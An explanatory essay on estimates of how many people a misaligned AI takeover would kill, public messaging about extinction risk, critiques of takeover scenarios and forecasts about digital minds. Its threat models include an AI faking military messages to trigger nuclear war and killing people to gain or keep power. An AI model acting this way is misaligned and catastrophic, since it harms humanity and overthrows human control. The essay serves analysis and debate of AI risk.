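In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and estimates how many people would die. He starts with deaths caused by the AIs' industrial expansion. He guesses there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. People would then survive the expansion in about 70 percent of takeovers (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He raises this figure slightly because some AIs might care a great deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes of extinction.

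| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4 percent |
| Killing people to win or keep power | 5 percent |
| Total | 24 percent, which he rounds to about 25 |

The 5 percent applies only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone, so adding the three probabilities slightly overstates the total. If the three causes were independent, the total would be 22.5 percent. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses.

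In the other 75 percent of takeovers, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die. The average share of people killed across all takeovers is therefore 25 + (0.75 × 35), or about 51 percent, which he rounds to half. That average covers outcomes ranging from few deaths to no survivors.

Commenters disputed how many people the takeover itself would kill. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. One commenter answered that coup leaders spare people because they want people to rule over, and an AI would not. Another suggested that an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war by faking messages between commanders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. A takeover that violent would also destroy many brains before anyone could scan them.

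His estimates have changed several times. In the discussion under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, so the chance of extinction given a takeover was about 33 percent. He later lowered the 50 percent estimate to 20 percent. After publishing his notes, he became more pessimistic about industrial expansion, giving it about a 35 percent chance of killing most people and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25 percent. If the 25 percent also refers to expansion alone, adding the other two causes brings the total to 34 percent.

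None of these numbers is the chance that people would survive only as copies. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the people uploaded would accept it on reflection. His 75 percent therefore includes worlds of contented uploads with no human bodies as well as worlds where people keep their bodies, while his 25 percent includes worlds where everyone is uploaded but would object on reflection, along with worlds where nothing of anyone remains. In the earlier discussion, he also didn't count people as killed if an AI froze their brains and later revived them.

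Christiano estimates that an AI takeover, if it happened, would be closer to 50 than 99 percent likely to involve billions of deaths, a lower threshold than extinction. He also objected that Soares had not explained why the chance was closer to 50 percent than to 1 percent. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports a separate estimate he gave on a podcast, a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that ends with many or most people dead. That figure already includes the chance of a takeover, so it should not be multiplied by another estimate of takeover.

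Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. In "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. They discuss futures in which it keeps some people, but regard them as niche possibilities that should not distract from extinction. They don't give a probability there for digital copies of human minds.

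### Whether warnings should mention survivors

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that it would be deceptive to tell the public that AI will almost certainly kill everyone if the claim is false and the speaker believes it is. The commenter said most people care much more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies, so the claim could frighten them into worrying more about AI. Soares cares more about the galaxies, so the commenter wanted him to be sure that he believed the claim because of good evidence and not because it was persuasive. The commenter compared such deception to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill all of humanity.

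Soares replied that he had written about an AI with no interest in people, and that every plausible future he saw for humanity after such a takeover involved what he would call death. He considered rescue by aliens one of several exotic afterlives. He said that people who believe in heaven warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that the friends might live on afterwards. But he agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system, an outcome he thought unlikely.

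His defence works better for stored copies than for living survivors. Someone who hears "everyone dies" and later learns that the AI might keep a scan of their brain on a disk has not been badly misled. They would have more reason to complain if the speaker privately thought billions of people might go on living in their bodies under an AI's rule. Greenblatt considers that quite likely, so he could not honestly use the slogan.

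Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralysed. *The title is reasonable*, a post answering the book's critics, argues that the title is probably true, though with less confidence than Yudkowsky and Soares. In a review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the blunt and the cautious campaigners both believe what they say, and that each side also thinks its own message is better publicity.

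Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people probably shouldn't change what anyone does now, because humanity would lose control of its future either way. His estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction assumes a takeover, and leaving out that condition can mislead people as badly as leaving out the survivors. One commenter had to reread his notes to find out whether the figure assumed a takeover, and asked him to say so in the conclusion. If the chance of a takeover were one in five, his figure would imply a 5 percent chance of extinction by that route.

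### Doubts about the takeover

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions whether the attack in *AI 2027* would work. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. The story's charts include cures for cancer and ageing, and mind uploading, by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

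He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. In a population with no immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so a reduction that large would bring the number to one or below and stop the disease from spreading widely. Constantly sequencing genetic material in the air could also reveal an engineered virus before the AI triggered it. Even a partial defence might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

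Buterin also suggests that people could replace their bodies with robots and send continuous backups to another robot on Mars. This would protect them from bioweapons by removing the bodies those weapons attack, so people could voluntarily bring about much the same world without human bodies.

Buterin's defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control local security, could not hack every defence at once, and had not persuaded everyone that defence was unnecessary. In the story, it has replaced the main AIs of both superpowers, and people trust it. His criticism is therefore stronger against the assumption that no other AI would be strong enough to help people than against the attack itself. He accepts that the outcome is uncertain and still wants to slow the development of superintelligence.

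Jakub Kraus criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book more broadly in a review for the legal and policy site Lawfare. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues that nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity, or how the world will change before one exists. Kraus finds it implausible that, in the book's fictional takeover, the makers of an AI called Sable do no real safety testing even though it can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. He thinks weaker AIs could watch for signs of scheming and help researchers align stronger ones.

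Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods tested on harmless AIs may fail on the first one capable of killing everyone, as a spacecraft tested on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus says they don't explain why there should be such a sharp break between harmless AIs and dangerous ones. Yudkowsky reportedly put the chance that AI would kill a particular journalist at 99.5 percent, an estimate Kraus considers premature. But he thinks it is too early for sceptics to declare victory, too.

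Some critics doubt that an AI would quickly become powerful enough to do any of this. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one argued that growth in the real world levels off, and that an AI would run into shortages of energy, materials and cooling, as well as laws and human opposition. Another commenter agreed that growth must eventually level off, but expected that to happen far above human ability. They guessed that AI would take about three years to go from doing a fifth of AI research to doing all of it, and less than six months more to become superintelligent. A slower rise would give people more time to build the defences that Buterin describes.

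Forecasts of AI progress differ too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in 2026 expected AI to complete 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, expected this by 2028. Both groups seem to have expected slower progress than the story describes. But METR added a new Anthropic model to its measurements only towards the end of the survey, so some forecasts may already have been out of date.

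### When digital minds might exist

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad also asked their 67 experts when a computer might first have experiences and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The median probability estimates were 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

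Most of these forecasts are about AI rather than copies of people. When the experts estimated what the first digital mind would be, they gave a median probability of 50 percent to a machine-learning system and 15 percent to a brain simulation, which need not copy a particular person. They thought brain simulations were more likely to be conscious in principle, but expected them to take longer to build. The neuroscientists who gave 2125 as their median date for a human emulation would probably agree about the timing.

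The sample was biased towards people who find digital minds plausible, which probably raises these figures too. The professional forecasters gave a median of 15 percent by 2040, compared with about 50 percent among the AI specialists and the digital-minds researchers. There were only seven forecasters, so the gap could partly be chance.

Many experts lowered their estimates because a catastrophe, such as human extinction or loss of control to AI, might come first. But an AI takeover could also make copied minds more likely, because it might lead someone to build them. Caviola and Saad report that some experts thought AIs in control might create digital minds out of curiosity, while others thought a superintelligence might have no reason to.

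Forecasters think Hanson's order of events, with uploads arriving before other human-level AI, is very unlikely. In December 2024, the median forecast from 429 people on the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* was 1.5 percent.

### Multiplying the premises

Without an estimate of the whole scenario, someone might try to multiply the chances of its parts. The table uses invented percentages to show how this works. The percentages for each premise apply only if everything in the rows above it has happened. The last two columns give the chance of the whole scenario if that premise takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

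| Premise | Low | Middle | High | Whole scenario at low | Whole scenario at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence takes over | 5% | 30% | 90% | 0.14% | 2.6% |
| It can copy most people's brains | 30% | 60% | 90% | 0.43% | 1.3% |
| It wants to keep the copies | 1% | 20% | 60% | 0.04% | 2.6% |
| It does not keep the bodies | 5% | 30% | 90% | 0.14% | 2.6% |
| No other AI prevents this | 50% | 80% | 95% | 0.54% | 1.0% |

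Multiplying the middle values gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.9 percent. The result changes in proportion to each value, so the most important premise is the one whose highest estimate is the largest multiple of its lowest. That premise is whether the AI wants copies, and its range changes the result sixtyfold. Better evidence about an AI's motives could narrow that range, and the takeover and the fate of the bodies would then matter most.

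The calculation goes wrong if people estimate each premise separately and multiply the results, because the same motive can affect several premises. Suppose there are 100 possible takeovers. In 60, the AI doesn't care about people and keeps neither their bodies nor copies of their minds. In 30, it is fond of people, keeps them alive and stores copies as backups. In the last 10, it wants only the information in their brains and keeps only copies. Copies exist in 40 of the 100 cases and bodies disappear in 70. Multiplying 40 percent by 70 percent gives 28 percent, but copies without bodies occur in only 10 percent of cases.

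Other connections between the premises make the scenario more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would imply. An AI clever enough to take over would probably be better than humans at scanning brains, so the second premise is more likely to be true if the first is.

Greenblatt acknowledges a similar link between the two reasons an AI might spare people, trade and its own kindness. If he came to think that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both. He puts the chance of enough kindness at 35 percent and, with some conditions, the chance of enough trade at 75 percent. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent. If kindness occurred only where trade would have worked anyway, that chance would be 75 percent.

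The table also leaves out every scenario without a takeover. People might give up their bodies under economic pressure, or ask a well-behaved superintelligence to upload them. These scenarios would need their own estimates, which would be added to the 0.9 percent.
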